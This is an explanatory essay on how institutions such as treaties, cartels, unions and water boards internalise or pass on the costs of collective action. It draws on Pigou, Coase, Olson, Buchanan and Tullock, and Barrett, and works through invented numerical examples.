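# Whether institutions can internalise the costs of coordinated action, and what makes some able to do so

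## What does coordinated action cost, and what does it mean to internalise the cost?

In economics and political science, an institution is a lasting set of rules that people follow in their dealings with one another, often together with a body that applies them. Fisheries treaties, law courts and insurance funds are all institutions. People set up institutions largely because acting together gets them things that none of them could get alone, such as a drained marsh or a ban on a poison. But acting together also has costs, and these often fall on people other than those who decide on the action. Internalising a cost means arranging for those who decide on an action to face its cost. Economists developed the idea for single factories. It also applies to groups of firms or states, but is harder to apply there because a group bears the cost of holding itself together before it has any effect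 on anyone else.

### Free riders and externalities

The usual starting point is the collective action problem. Garrett Cullity's *The Free Rider Problem* (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines this as a situation in which all members of a group would be better off if everyone did a certain thing than if no one did, but their conflicting interests threaten to leave them all worse off than if everyone had. Many such problems are free rider problems, in which someone can enjoy the result of a joint action without contributing to it. According to Cullity, the temptation to free ride arises when what each member gets depends mainly on the others' contributions, contributing costs a member more than they get back from it, and one member's choice has little effect on what the rest do. In an example he quotes from David Hume, two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share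 because each sees that the project will fail if he drops out, but a thousand neighbours cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the others.

Suppose four states, North, South, East and West, lie around an inland sea. Workshops in each state make a cheap dye, and the waste kills fish. The dye trade earns each state $20 million a year, and the waste from each state's workshops does $32 million of damage, spread evenly over the four coasts. A state that closes its workshops gives up $20 million but spares its own fishermen only $8 million of damage, while its neighbours get the other $24 million of benefit. So no state closes its workshops alone. If all four close them, each gives up $20 million, avoids $32 million of damage and ends up $12 million ahead. But any one state would do better, ending up $24 million ahead, if the other three closed their workshops and it kept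 its own open.

The $24 million of damage that each state's waste does to its neighbours is an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone who had no part in deciding on it. The British economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic account in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He compared what an investment yields to the investor with what it yields to society, and looked for cases where the two differ. One of his examples was factory smoke, which damages buildings and vegetables and raises everyone's bills for washing and lighting, though nobody charges the factory for this. A better contract between the factory and its customers would not help, because the people under the smoke are not parties to the contract. Pigou therefore turned to the state, which can tax activities that harm others without charge and subsidise those that benefit others without reward.

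CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, a unit in a free online textbook, works out such a tax for banana plantations whose pesticide poisons a fishery. Bananas sell at $400 a ton. Left alone, the plantations grow 80,000 tons a year, the point at which one more ton would cost them more than $400. But at 38,000 tons the last ton already costs society the full $400, of which the plantation bears $295 and the fishermen $105. The right tax is the difference between the two marginal costs (the costs of one more ton) at that output:

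tax = marginal social cost − marginal private cost = $400 − $295 = $105

With a tax of $105 on every ton, a planter keeps $295 of the price and stops at 38,000 tons because producing more is no longer profitable. This works even if he doesn't care about fish. But it requires a government with the power to tax him, and the four states around the inland sea have no government above them, so they have to make an agreement.

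### What the agreement costs, and whom

The first costs are agreement costs, the costs of negotiating, monitoring and enforcing the closure. They bring back the original free rider problem in a milder form, though economists sometimes treat them as minor. Suppose inspectors and lawyers cost $8 million a year, or $2 million for each of the four states. Each state would rather the other three paid the inspectors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that a group that uses penalties to stop free riding has exchanged one free rider problem for a more tolerable one, because it now spends resources on monitoring and punishment that it would have saved if its members had cooperated willingly.

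Another cost is the members' burden, which is what the members lose by doing what they agreed to do. The example so far has spread this burden evenly, which real cases hardly ever do. Suppose West earns $50 million a year from dye and the other three earn $10 million each, with total damage as before. Closure and inspection now cost West $52 million a year and spare it $32 million, so West loses $20 million by an agreement that leaves each of its neighbours $20 million better off. The four together still gain $40 million, but West will refuse unless its neighbours pay it between $20 million and the $60 million they gain. Strictly, on Cullity's definition, the four do not face a collective action problem until someone offers that payment, because without it closure is not better for every member. The burden is also uneven within West, where the dyers lose their wages, the fishermen gain, and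 the minister who signs the treaty may neither lose nor gain.

Harm to outsiders is the easiest of these costs to overlook. Weavers in a fifth country, across the mountains, used to buy the dye. Nobody consulted them about the closure, and they now lose $15 million a year because they pay more for a worse dye. The closure is still worthwhile overall, because the four members gain $40 million. But if the weavers lost $60 million, the five countries together would be $20 million worse off, and the four members' accounts would look exactly the same.

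Some economists would not count the weavers' loss as an externality, because it reaches them only through a price. Pigou argues, for example, that when a better machine undercuts an older one, the owners of the old machine lose but their customers gain as much from the lower price, so the loss is no cost to society. *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (Demsetz 1967) counts effects through prices as externalities. This wider definition fits the question about institutions better, because that question is partly about who bears the cost, and a gain to somebody else does not reimburse the weavers. Its drawback is that almost every decision changes some price, so externalities are everywhere, and what matters is how large they are and who bears them.

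### Charging those who decide, or repaying those who lose

People use "internalise" to mean either that those who decide on an action face its cost, or that someone compensates the people it hurts. Before arguing that the parties might often bargain their way to a solution, Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, describes what most economists then recommended for a smoking factory, which was to make the owner liable to the people the smoke injures or to tax him according to the smoke. The two remedies may cost the owner about the same, but the neighbours receive money only if he is liable to them.

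Demsetz's definition shows how much the two meanings can differ. He defines internalising as a process, usually a change in property rights, that makes the effects of an action bear on everyone involved. His example is the military draft, where taxpayers get an army and conscripts bear much of its cost. Demsetz sees two ways to make that cost bear on taxpayers. They could pay soldiers enough to volunteer, or they could let conscripts buy their way out. In the second case, a taxpayer who wants to keep an unwilling soldier has to turn down the soldier's money, and so feels what the soldier's service costs. Both arrangements internalise the cost in Demsetz's sense, and he applies the same reasoning to slaves who buy their freedom from their owners. Yet hardly anyone would say that a slave who had paid for his freedom had been compensated. It is safer to keep "internalise" for the first meaning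 and to speak of compensation where the losers get something back.

An institution can therefore do either, both or neither. For the weavers' $15 million the possibilities look like this:

| Arrangement | Do the four states face the loss? | Do the weavers get it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Some outside body taxes the four states and keeps the money | Yes | No |
| Taxpayers in the weavers' own country pay relief | No | Yes |
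| The four states are liable and pay the weavers | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody pays anything | No | No |

In the banana model, a tax of $105 a ton on 38,000 tons brings the government about $4 million a year. The fishermen gain from cleaner water, since banana output has more than halved, but they receive none of the tax and bear the remaining damage themselves. If the government instead orders the planters to compensate the fishermen for the damage from each ton, the planters stop at the same 38,000 tons and the fishermen recover all their losses. The planters then pay under $3 million, because the damage rises from $50 for the first ton to $105 for the last, while the tax charges $105 for every ton. Planters under the tax therefore pay more than the damage they do. How far the tax helps the people harmed depends on how the government spends it. Pigou mentions the British duty on petrol, which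 the government spent on the roads that motor cars were wearing out. The spending repaired some of the harm, though he thought the duty a very incomplete example.

The model's case of relief paid by taxpayers has a real example in the French Caribbean islands of Guadeloupe and Martinique. According to CORE Econ's *Bananas, fish, and cancer*, plantations there used the pesticide chlordecone from 1972 until France banned it in 1993, although it had been listed as carcinogenic in 1979. CORE Econ estimates that planters would have given it up altogether if they had had to compensate everyone they harmed, since each ton of bananas grown with it cost society more than its market price. For more than twenty years nobody taxed the pesticide, banned it or made the planters pay, which puts the islands in the bottom row of the table. Twenty years after the ban, Martinique's fishermen blockaded the harbour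 at Fort-de-France until the government in Paris promised them $2.6 million in aid. Because the aid came from the state, long after the last legal use, it gave planters no reason to choose a different chemical.

When decision-makers have to fund public relief themselves, they face some of the cost of their decision. If West's government pays its redundant dyers from its own budget, the ministers who signed the agreement bear at least part of its cost. They bear none of the cost of relief that the weavers' government pays to the weavers.

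Liability both discourages harm and compensates the people harmed. A car maker that has to pay the people injured by a faulty design has a reason to design more carefully, and the injured get their money. But a court has to establish who caused the harm, who suffered it, and how much the damage was worth. CORE Econ gives the example of a reckless driver, who has to pay for a house he skids into but not for his share of a traffic jam. The same chapter adds that the law leaves so many gaps because those who profit from a harm are often powerful enough to stop the legislation. The chapter makes this point about large companies, but it applies at least as much to four governments acting together.

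### When the group succeeds and outsiders pay

A group that overcomes free riding has solved a problem for its members, but not necessarily the problems its actions create for outsiders. Cullity's definition covers only what is better or worse for members of the group.

A price-fixing cartel shows this better than any treaty. Firms that ought to compete agree to keep their prices up, but each is tempted to undercut the others and take their customers. Like the clean sea for the four states, the high price benefits every member, and each would prefer that the others did the restraining. In December 2025 the European Commission announced fines on three makers of car starter batteries and their trade association for agreeing "to introduce a surcharge for the sale of their ...", according to the Commission statement carried by EU Reporter (2025). The cartel had lasted a decade, according to European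 Interest's *Commission fines car battery makers for antitrust breach* (2025). That is impressive collective action by rivals who each stood to gain by cheating, but the cost fell on the buyers, including European car manufacturers.

The dye makers would happily make dye without killing fish, but the battery makers could not have run their cartel without overcharging someone, because the buyers' loss was the members' income. Anything that helps a cartel hold together, such as a trade association or a good way of catching cheats, therefore makes everyone outside it worse off. The weavers might add that the four states have also agreed to cut off a supply, and that to people across the mountains, a treaty to save fish looks much like a conspiracy to raise prices. The treaty differs in that it benefits the fishery, but the weavers get no share of that benefit.

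The fines totalled €72 million, according to MLex's *EU battery cartel decision summary and hearing officer report published* (2026). Antitrust law, which forbids such agreements, thus acted like a belated tax by charging those who had made the decision and sending the money to the public purse. Buyers have to claim compensation for their own losses separately. The €72 million is hard to interpret without knowing what the surcharge cost buyers over those years.

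### Four questions for any joint action

The same questions can be put to a treaty, a compensation fund or a cartel.

1. Who decided? The answer should name the people or the body with the vote or the signature. "West" is too vague if a minister signed and the dyers had no say.
2. Who bore the cost? Agreement costs, the members' burden and harm to outsiders need separate answers, because an institution that looks after its own members very well may do nothing for anyone else.
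3. Who paid in the end? It may have been those who decided, those who lost, or taxpayers with no connection to either, and it matters whether the money reached the people who had borne the loss.
4. How much of the cost did the payment cover?

The last question is usually the hardest to answer. New York began charging motorists $9 to enter Manhattan's central business district in early 2025. According to CORE Econ, a study by Cody Cook and co-authors found that the charge sped up traffic there by 15%. Drivers therefore face some of the cost of their driving, but the faster traffic doesn't show whether $9 matches the delay and fumes that one more car imposes on everyone else. The comparison is harder still in Martinique, where chlordecone will probably stay in the soil for 700 years and aid to the fishermen was $2.6 million.

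## Why would those who decide take account of costs that fall on others?

No higher authority can tax the four states around the inland sea or hold them liable. They might still refrain from harming others, either because they suffer some of the damage themselves or because the people who would suffer have a vote and can refuse. Economists have studied both possibilities, and the related idea of drawing an institution's boundary to include everyone it affects.

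### Groups that suffer part of the damage they do

How much of the damage must a group suffer before it holds back? The American economist Mancur Olson, in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), gave a simple answer. He had in mind trade unions, trade associations and cartels, which lobby for favours or hold up prices. Suppose that the members of such an organisation earn a share s of their society's income, and that a tariff would bring them a certain gain. The tariff also shrinks the society's total output, because it draws workers and capital into an industry where they produce less of value than before. The members belong to the society too, so on average they lose their share of whatever it loses. The tariff pays them as long as

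gain − s × social loss > 0, or in other words, social loss ÷ gain < 1 ÷ s

An organisation whose members earn 1 per cent of the national income therefore has no reason to stop until the damage to the country reaches a hundred times its own gain. To gain $10 million, it would let the country lose up to $1 billion. If its members earned a third of the national income, it would stop when the damage reached three times its gain, or $30 million.

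The same arithmetic explains why the dye workshops stay open. Each state bears a quarter of the damage its own waste does, so it would close them only if the damage came to more than four times what the dye earns. The damage is $32 million and the dye earns $20 million, a ratio of only 1.6. The four states bear none of the loss to the weavers across the mountains, so that loss would not stop them however large it was. The group's decision therefore depends on its share of the damage. Olson uses its share of national income as a stand-in, which is reasonable for a loss that spreads through the whole economy but misleading for one that falls on a particular place.

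A group has an encompassing interest when it makes up enough of society to bear much of the harm its actions cause. *Why both the right and the left have failed*, Olson's short summary of the book, gives some organisations in Scandinavia and West Germany as examples. Most organisations are much narrower, and Olson compares them to wrestlers in a china shop, who break more than they carry off. Narrow organisations also have little reason to act for society's benefit. If an organisation whose members receive 1 per cent of national income pays for a campaign to close tax loopholes, they get only about 1 per cent of the benefit, so the campaign has to yield about a hundred times its cost before they gain from it.

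The groups that organise most easily tend to be narrow ones. *How Bright are the Northern Lights?*, Olson's study of Sweden, gives the example of an industry with three large firms of about equal size. Each firm gets a third of any favour the industry wins, which is usually enough to make lobbying worthwhile, and three firms can keep bargaining until they all contribute. But the three together may account for only 1 per cent of the economy, so they bear hardly any of the damage the favour does to it. The cost often falls on consumers, taxpayers or the unemployed, who are too numerous and too scattered to organise. Olson therefore rejected the idea that the leaders of all a country's interest groups could bargain their way to an efficient policy, since many of the people affected would have no leader to represent them.

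Even a very broad group can sacrifice a minority. Olson's formula limits waste, but a transfer that wastes nothing costs the takers nothing, however much others lose. A federation that represents most of a country's workers might agree to close the coal mines because imported coal is cheaper for everyone else. National output would rise and the members would be better off on average, but the miners would be out of work. The limit on waste is also fairly loose, since a group with half of the national income would still destroy nearly $2 to win $1.

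The formula also leaves out leaders, whose interests may differ from those of their members. Olson observed that officers seldom close down an association that gives them jobs and power. Drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, he argued that a leader who makes his living from an organisation will find it a new purpose when the old one disappears. Olson's example is an association of horse-team drivers that goes on to represent truck drivers. A leader whose position depends on winning some visible favour this year may personally bear almost none of the damage, even when his members bear a third of it. The members could restrain him, but each would have to spend time studying questions on which a single vote has almost no effect. Most people sensibly don't, which Olson calls "rational ignorance".

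### Rulers and majorities

*The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) applies the same reasoning to governments. It begins with a bandit leader who takes control of a territory. Because he can take from the same people every year, he gains when they produce more, so he limits his theft to a tax and pays for public goods that make them more productive. McGuire and Olson prove that a majority whose members earn income in the market redistributes less to itself than such a ruler would. If the majority earns a large enough share of market income, it redistributes nothing to itself, and they call its interest "super-encompassing".

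Suppose a country would produce $100 billion a year without taxes, and each percentage point of tax makes people produce $1 billion less. (Real economies are probably less sensitive than this.) A ruler who lives entirely on taxes sets the rate at 50 per cent. Output falls to $50 billion and he collects $25 billion, the most he can get. Suppose instead that a majority of voters, who earn 40 per cent of all market income, tax everyone and share the proceeds among themselves. They stop at about 17 per cent, with output at $83 billion, because a higher rate would lose them more in earnings than it took from the minority. If the majority earns 60 per cent of market income, any tax would lose it more than it gained, so it doesn't tax at all.

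The ruler's spending follows Olson's formula too. At a tax rate of 50 per cent he collects half of any increase in output, so he will pay for a road if it raises output by more than twice its cost.

A leader's incentive to take account of costs that fall on others depends on how long he expects to stay in office. In Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), an autocrat with a secure hold on power has an encompassing interest in his country's prosperity, but one who expects a short reign gains more by confiscating whatever he can, because his successor will collect the future taxes. A minister who signs a treaty a year before he retires is in a similar position. His country may bear a large share of the damage from a bad agreement, but most of that damage will come after he has left.

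The result for majorities protects minorities less than it appears to. The majority in the example spares the minority because a general tax discourages everyone from producing, including the majority's own members. If the majority could instead seize a small ethnic group's land without much effect on output, its large share of the national income would give it no reason to refrain.

### Giving a vote to those who would suffer

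People who cannot rely on the majority's self-interest to protect them may want a vote with enough weight to stop a decision that hurts them. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagine a person choosing how many members of a group must agree before it can act, without yet knowing what the group will have to decide. They weigh two costs. External costs are what this person expects to lose through others' decisions against his interests. Decision costs, which are part of the agreement costs, are the time and effort he expects to spend on reaching agreement.

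External costs are highest when any single member can commit everyone. In a town where any resident could order repairs to his own street at public expense, each would order too many, because he would get most of the benefit and pay a sliver of the tax. As the rule requires more people to agree, fewer decisions go against any given person, and when everybody has to agree, none do. Decision costs rise with the number of consents, and they rise very steeply near the end. The best rule is the number of consents, K, that gives the lowest value of

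external costs at K + decision costs at K

For one member of a council of ten towns, the figures might look like this, in thousands of dollars a year (all of them invented):

| Towns that must agree | External costs | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 5 | 50 | 8 | 58 |
| 6 | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| 7 | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| 8 | 20 | 27 | 47 |
| 9 | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| 10 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

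The cost is lowest when the council needs eight votes to act. If each town would lose $50,000 a year through its neighbours' careless building and drainage without a council, then a council is worth having only if it requires seven or eight votes. Requiring only six would leave each town too exposed to decisions that harm it, and requiring nine would make the towns spend too long arguing. The best number also depends on the subject. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to want something close to unanimity where the group could take away their property, and to accept less for routine services. They see nothing special in a simple majority, because requiring 51 per cent of voters to agree does not seem much better than requiring 49 per cent.

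Unanimity protects every voter, because nobody has to accept a loss without compensation. In the uneven version of the dye example, West loses if its workshops close, but its three neighbours gain more than it loses. If three votes out of four could bind everyone, the neighbours would close the workshops and pay nothing. West could neither prevent the decision nor claim damages, so Buchanan and Tullock's chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* counts its loss as an externality, like the damage from a factory's smoke. If all four must agree, the neighbours have to buy West's consent, which they can afford to do. Buchanan and Tullock argue that, in general, if a measure brings more gain than loss, the gainers can pay enough to win everybody's consent, provided that bargaining costs nothing.

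The protection starts from what people already have, which is not always fair. In Buchanan and Tullock's version of the smoking factory, the neighbours pay taxes to subsidise the owner's smoke-abatement machine, because he must also agree. Likewise, a rule that lets West hold out for payment treats West as entitled to pollute the sea.

Bargaining has its own costs, though, and they can be large when everyone must agree. West's payment could be anything between $20 million and $60 million. Within that range, every dollar West gains is a dollar its neighbours lose, so both sides have reason to bluff about what they would accept, and the money they spend on lawyers to do so does nothing to protect the fish. North, South and East can also hold out, since each has a veto. Buchanan and Tullock's chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making* describes a practical remedy used in some American towns, where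 an owner can change the use of a plot unless the owners of 20 per cent of the nearby property object. Winning over 80 per cent of the neighbours is much easier than winning over all of them, because the applicant can ignore anyone who asks too much and approach someone else. This remedy is harder to apply to sovereign states because they can stay out of a treaty altogether, which limits how large a stable coalition of states can grow.

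A vote also protects only those who have one, so the weavers could lose everything even under a unanimity rule among the four states. Buchanan and Tullock argue that a person accepts less than unanimity because he expects to win some votes and lose others. They concede that the argument has little force in a society that has split into lasting blocs, one of them already dominant. If two of the ten towns lose every vote, the eight-vote rule gives them no protection.

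### Boundaries that match the effects

Buchanan and Tullock mention charging for public services according to use or benefit as another way to make collective decisions less threatening. If the people who want a pumping station pay for it, everyone else has less reason to insist on a veto.

Olson took this further in a 1969 article, *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"*. When a town's sewage plant also cleans the river for people downstream, the town pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it builds too small a plant. When a national government builds a dike for one valley, taxpayers elsewhere help pay for it without benefiting, and they may well vote against it even if it is worth more than it costs. Olson's remedy was to match each government's boundary to the area that benefits from what it provides, so that the same people decide, pay and benefit. In his later formula,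 this brings the deciding group's share of the effects close to one.

The American economist Wallace Oates explained in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972) why a larger government is not always better. A large government tends to provide the same thing everywhere, although people in different places want different things. If a service has no effects outside each locality and costs no less to provide on a large scale, local governments that suit local tastes will do at least as well as a uniform national policy. A government should therefore be large enough to take in the effects of its decisions and no larger. But different effects cover different areas. Smoke spreads with the wind and floods follow the river, so a country that applied the principle literally would need a separate government for each.

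The Netherlands has separate governments for water, 21 regional water boards whose borders broadly follow the drainage of the land. Their predecessors go back to the thirteenth century. The boards look after dikes, water levels and waste water. The Dutch sum up their principle as *belang, betaling, zeggenschap*: those who have an interest in the work pay for it, and those who pay have a say. Residents and the owners of buildings, farmland and nature reserves pay a levy, with a separate rate for each group. Voters elect most of each board, and some seats are reserved for farmers and managers of nature reserves. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that long-lived irrigation communities similarly match what members contribute to what they receive.

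In the Middle Ages, the link between having a stake in a dike and contributing to its upkeep was often more direct. A landowner behind a dike had to maintain a stretch of it himself. If he could not, he might have to plant his spade in the dike and give up his land to whoever pulled the spade out and took over the work. He could hardly free ride on his neighbours' work under this rule, and if he lost his land, the new owner maintained his stretch of the dike.

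People still argue about who has an interest within a board's boundaries. Farmers generally want a low water table so that the ground can support their machinery, but drained peat shrinks, which can damage houses and dry out nature reserves. A group with reserved seats can shift some of that cost on to neighbours inside the same boundary. Before the 2023 water board elections, the Dutch parliament abolished the reserved seats for business and left two each for farmers and nature managers. The boundaries also stop at the national border, but much of the water comes down the Rhine from countries whose inhabitants neither pay the levy nor vote for the boards.

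### Wage bargaining as a test

Whether broad groups really behave better is an empirical question that a single country cannot settle. Sweden had many strong interest groups, escaped the wartime destruction that broke up such groups elsewhere, and still grew well after the Second World War. According to Econlib, an online economics library, Olson admitted that Sweden looked like a counterexample to his theory that interest groups slow an economy down. He answered that its groups were encompassing, since nearly all unionised manual workers belonged to a single organisation and the employers' bodies were also inclusive. Gustafsson (1986), in *Rise and Decline of Nations: Sweden*, found little support for Olson's claim about broad groups and pointed out that Sweden had grown strongly between 1870 and 1970 with a number of well-organised interest groups. Olson's answer would be stronger if someone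 had measured how encompassing the organisations were in a range of countries before looking at the economic results.

In *Bargaining Structure, Corporatism and Macroeconomic Performance* (1988), Lars Calmfors and John Driffill ranked 17 rich countries by how centralised their wage bargaining was, meaning how far unions cooperated with other unions, and employers with other employers, in negotiating pay. Austria, Norway and Sweden were at the centralised end and the United States and Canada at the other, with countries such as West Germany, Belgium and Australia in between. They then compared the countries' unemployment, employment and two combined scores for the years before and after the 1973 oil shock. One score was unemployment plus inflation, and the other was unemployment plus the current-account deficit, which is roughly the amount by which a country's payments abroad exceed its earnings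 there.

Countries with highly centralised or highly decentralised wage bargaining tended to have lower unemployment than those in between. Calmfors and Driffill explained this by who bears the cost of a wage rise. A union that bargains with a single firm knows that a large rise will make the firm's goods dearer than its rivals' and put its members out of work. A union that bargains for a whole industry has less to fear, because all the rivals face the same rise and can put up their prices together, and most of the customers who pay those prices work in other industries. A national federation cannot pass the cost on so easily, because its members buy much of what they make and a general wage rise comes back to them as higher prices.

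Olson's formula accounts for only one side of this hump. It explains why a national federation should show more restraint than an industrial union, but it also implies that a union in a single firm should show the least, because that union bears the smallest share of any loss to society. The formula leaves out competition, which restrains such a union. A narrow group may therefore do little damage if its customers can go elsewhere, which buyers of car batteries could not do while the cartel lasted.

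Later research weakened the case for the hump. The sample had only seventeen countries, and the good results at the decentralised end depended heavily on Japan and Switzerland. In *Wage Determination* (1990), David Soskice argued that Calmfors and Driffill had misclassified both countries. Their unions and firms signed agreements at a low level, but strong employers' networks coordinated wages across the economy. When he ranked countries by coordination instead of centralisation, the hump disappeared and more coordination was associated with lower unemployment. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) then compared a wider range of bargaining systems in its 1997 *Employment Outlook*. It found that coordinated bargaining was associated with less unequal pay, but it found few reliable links with employment or inflation, hump-shaped or otherwise.

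The OECD's *Negotiating Our Way Up* (2019), which uses data from 1980 to 2015, is more favourable to coordination. Countries with coordinated bargaining had higher employment than those where firms bargained entirely on their own, and young people, women and low-skilled workers also did better there. This is some evidence against the fear that broad unions protect their own members at the expense of people looking for work. But these are correlations, and countries with coordinated bargaining differ from the others in many ways besides how they set wages.

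Wage bargaining can be coordinated without one enormous organisation. In Germany and Sweden, the unions and employers in export manufacturing have often settled first, and other industries have taken their settlement as a guide. Exporters quickly lose foreign customers if wages rise too fast, so those who set the pace have good reason to avoid setting it too high, even though they are a small part of the economy. However, their settlement may also largely determine the pay of nurses and shop workers.

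Broad organisations also tend to be slow. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) argues that organised groups decide slowly, and so hold back new technology and delay the response to economic shocks. This fits Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning that the cost of agreement grows with the number of people who have to agree. The OECD found slower productivity growth in centralised systems that covered a large part of the workforce, perhaps because firms there had less freedom to adjust pay to their own circumstances.

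Firms in Sweden complained that national bargaining had narrowed the gaps between high and low wages for years. Engineering employers wanted to pay skilled workers more, and in 1983 they and the metalworkers' union left the central negotiations and signed their own agreement.

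## Why do voluntary agreements among states leave costs uncovered?

Sweden's engineering employers were free to leave the central wage negotiations. States are at least as free to leave a treaty, and they can also refuse to join. This freedom is a problem for the idea in economics that people can settle externalities by bargaining, even without a government tax.

### Bargaining when nobody has to attend

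Coase illustrated the idea with a rancher whose cattle stray and destroy a neighbouring farmer's crops. Suppose a third steer would destroy $3 worth of crops a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he keeps the steer only if it earns him more than $3. If the law lets cattle roam, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give the steer up, and a rancher who refuses loses the $3 he could have had. The steer costs him $3 either way, so he keeps the same number of cattle, and the law only settles who pays whom. This assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase treated as a starting point rather than a description of the world.

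Economists call the general claim the Coase theorem, though Medema (2020) observes that they disagree about what it assumes and claims. In a modern version from Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, if property rights are clear and enforced, everyone is fully informed and negotiating costs nothing, voluntary bargaining leads to an efficient outcome, meaning that no change could make one party better off without hurting another. Under these conditions, West's neighbours around the inland sea would pay West to close its workshops, and the fish would recover.

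Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, objected that the Coase theorem assumes every party takes part in the bargaining. If bargaining is really voluntary, each party first decides whether to take part, and only those who choose to do so then bargain. People can enjoy a public good whether or not they have paid for it, so a party can free ride by not taking part. Dixit and Olson found that outcomes in their model ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and that even very small transaction costs could prevent the efficient outcome.

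A defender of the theorem could reply that property rights are incomplete if nobody can exclude those who don't pay, or that the parties ought to be able to find the efficient outcome if there is one. Ellingsen and Paltseva therefore built an example that avoids both objections. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together and split the cost, each gains 8. But family A can refuse to negotiate, wait for family B to buy a cable, and then bargain for access. The two would split the value of A's access equally, so B would gain 5 from buying the poor cable and only 4 from buying the good one. B therefore buys the poor cable. A gains 10 instead of 8, and the island gets the poor cable even though both families value the good one more.

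The example assumes that A can ignore B's offers and that A makes no early offer of its own. Ellingsen and Paltseva think the second assumption is debatable, and it is doubtful for states too, since a government that boycotts a conference can still send a proposal. They also point out that the problem did not come up in Coase's own examples because each had two parties, one harming the other, so there was nobody to free ride.

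Hong and Lim (2016) had people play Dixit and Olson's game in a laboratory. The results were less than fully efficient, but more efficient than the theory predicted, particularly in larger groups. People seem somewhat more willing to participate than the theory assumes.

### Ten equal states

No third party can enforce a treaty among states, so its members must want to keep it. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) works out what such treaties can achieve. The simple example below applies the same reasoning to invented figures.

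Ten equal states can each restrain some harmful activity or carry on with it. Restraint costs a state 3.5 (billions of dollars, say) and brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, including the state itself. If k states restrain themselves,

each of those k states gets k − 3.5, and each of the others gets k

A state acting alone would lose 3.5 and gain 1 by restraining itself, so without an agreement no state restrains itself and each gets 0. If all ten do, each gets 6.5, for a total of 65.

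Suppose that ten states first choose whether to join an agreement, and that the members then do whatever is best for the members as a group. Each member's restraint costs it 3.5 and brings a benefit of 1 to every state, including outsiders. With three members, each one's restraint would bring the group only 3, less than it costs, so none of them restrain. With four members, it brings the group 4, so all four restrain. Each member then gains 0.5 after costs and each of the six outsiders gains 4, for a total of 26.

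VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* gives the conditions under which an agreement like this is stable. It must be profitable for its members, no member must want to leave (internal stability), and no outsider must want to join (external stability). The group of four is profitable, and the other two conditions are easy to check:

1. If a member leaves, the remaining three stop restraining themselves and everyone gets 0. The leaver had 0.5, so it stays.
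2. If an outsider joins, five states restrain and the newcomer gets 5 − 3.5 = 1.5. It had 4, so it stays out.

A group of five does not last, because a member that leaves gets 4 instead of 1.5 while the other four continue their restraint. The participation condition, that joining and obeying must be worth more to a state than staying out, holds for the fourth state but not for the fifth. The four members spend 14 on restraint that is worth 40 to the ten states, and 24 of that 40 goes to states that spent nothing. The larger loss is the further 39 that all ten could have shared if everyone had joined.

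The ten could not credibly threaten to let the treaty lapse if anyone left. A leaver would lose the whole 6.5 if they did so, but once one state had left, the other nine would get 5.5 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping. Barrett also studied states that face the same choice repeatedly, and he allowed only threats that the members would not want to renegotiate when the time came. In both of his models, when many countries shared the resource, treaties improved little on what states would do without them.

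The size of the stable group depends on the cost of restraint. If restraint cost 8.5 instead of 3.5, nine states would join and secure gains of 13.5, but even full cooperation would be worth only 15 in total. If it cost 1.5, only two would join, and they would secure 17 out of a possible 85. At least in this example, the agreement has the fewest members when cooperation would be worth most.

States had negotiated more than 140 multilateral environmental treaties by 1991, according to figures cited by FAO, the United Nations agency for food and agriculture. That is compatible with Barrett's result if many of these treaties require little more than their members would have done anyway. Splitting states between two treaties does not help much, since VoxEU reports that Barrett's result still holds if the number of states is large. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is harder to explain.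 Osmani and Tol point out that the basic model cannot account for a treaty with so many members, and that its assumptions therefore need changing. The protocol used both payments and trade restrictions, which the example has so far left out.

### Paying states to join

The four members could try to pay a fifth state to join. The fifth would lose 2.5 by joining, since it would get 1.5 instead of 4. The four would gain 1 each from its restraint, or 4 in total, so they could pay the 2.5 and still have 1.5 to share. Each would end up with 0.875 instead of 0.5.

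But each of the four would now do better by leaving. A member that left would get 4, because the fifth state and the three remaining members would still make a group of four, and restraint is worthwhile for a group of that size even without payments. The economists Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco showed in 1993 that payments alone cannot enlarge a stable group of this kind, but that payments can do so if some states commit themselves to the group.

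If the original four could bind themselves both to restrain and to pay, they could buy the restraint of all six outsiders for 15. Each of the four would then get 2.75 instead of 0.5. But each of the six would get 9, so every state would rather be paid than be one of the four that pay. It is also hard for a government to make such a commitment, because later governments have to keep approving the money.

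### Penalising states that stay out

A penalty can keep all ten states in the agreement without any payment. Each state gets 6.5 if all of them stay, but one that leaves gets 9 if the other nine carry on. A penalty of 2.5 cancels that gain, and a larger one makes leaving worse than staying. Dixit and Olson similarly concluded that a form of coercion could restore the efficient outcome in their model.

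The difficulty is getting enough states to impose the penalty. Suppose that each member restricts trade with outsiders, which costs each outsider 0.4 per member and costs the members nothing. Four members can impose a penalty of only 1.6, so the outsiders stay out. Six can impose 2.4, which is still slightly too little. Once seven have joined, the penalty is 2.8, the remaining three want to join, and nobody wants to leave. In this example, states mainly need to be confident that enough others will join. In practice, restricting trade also costs the members something, and a large economy may retaliate, so a small group may be unwilling to start.

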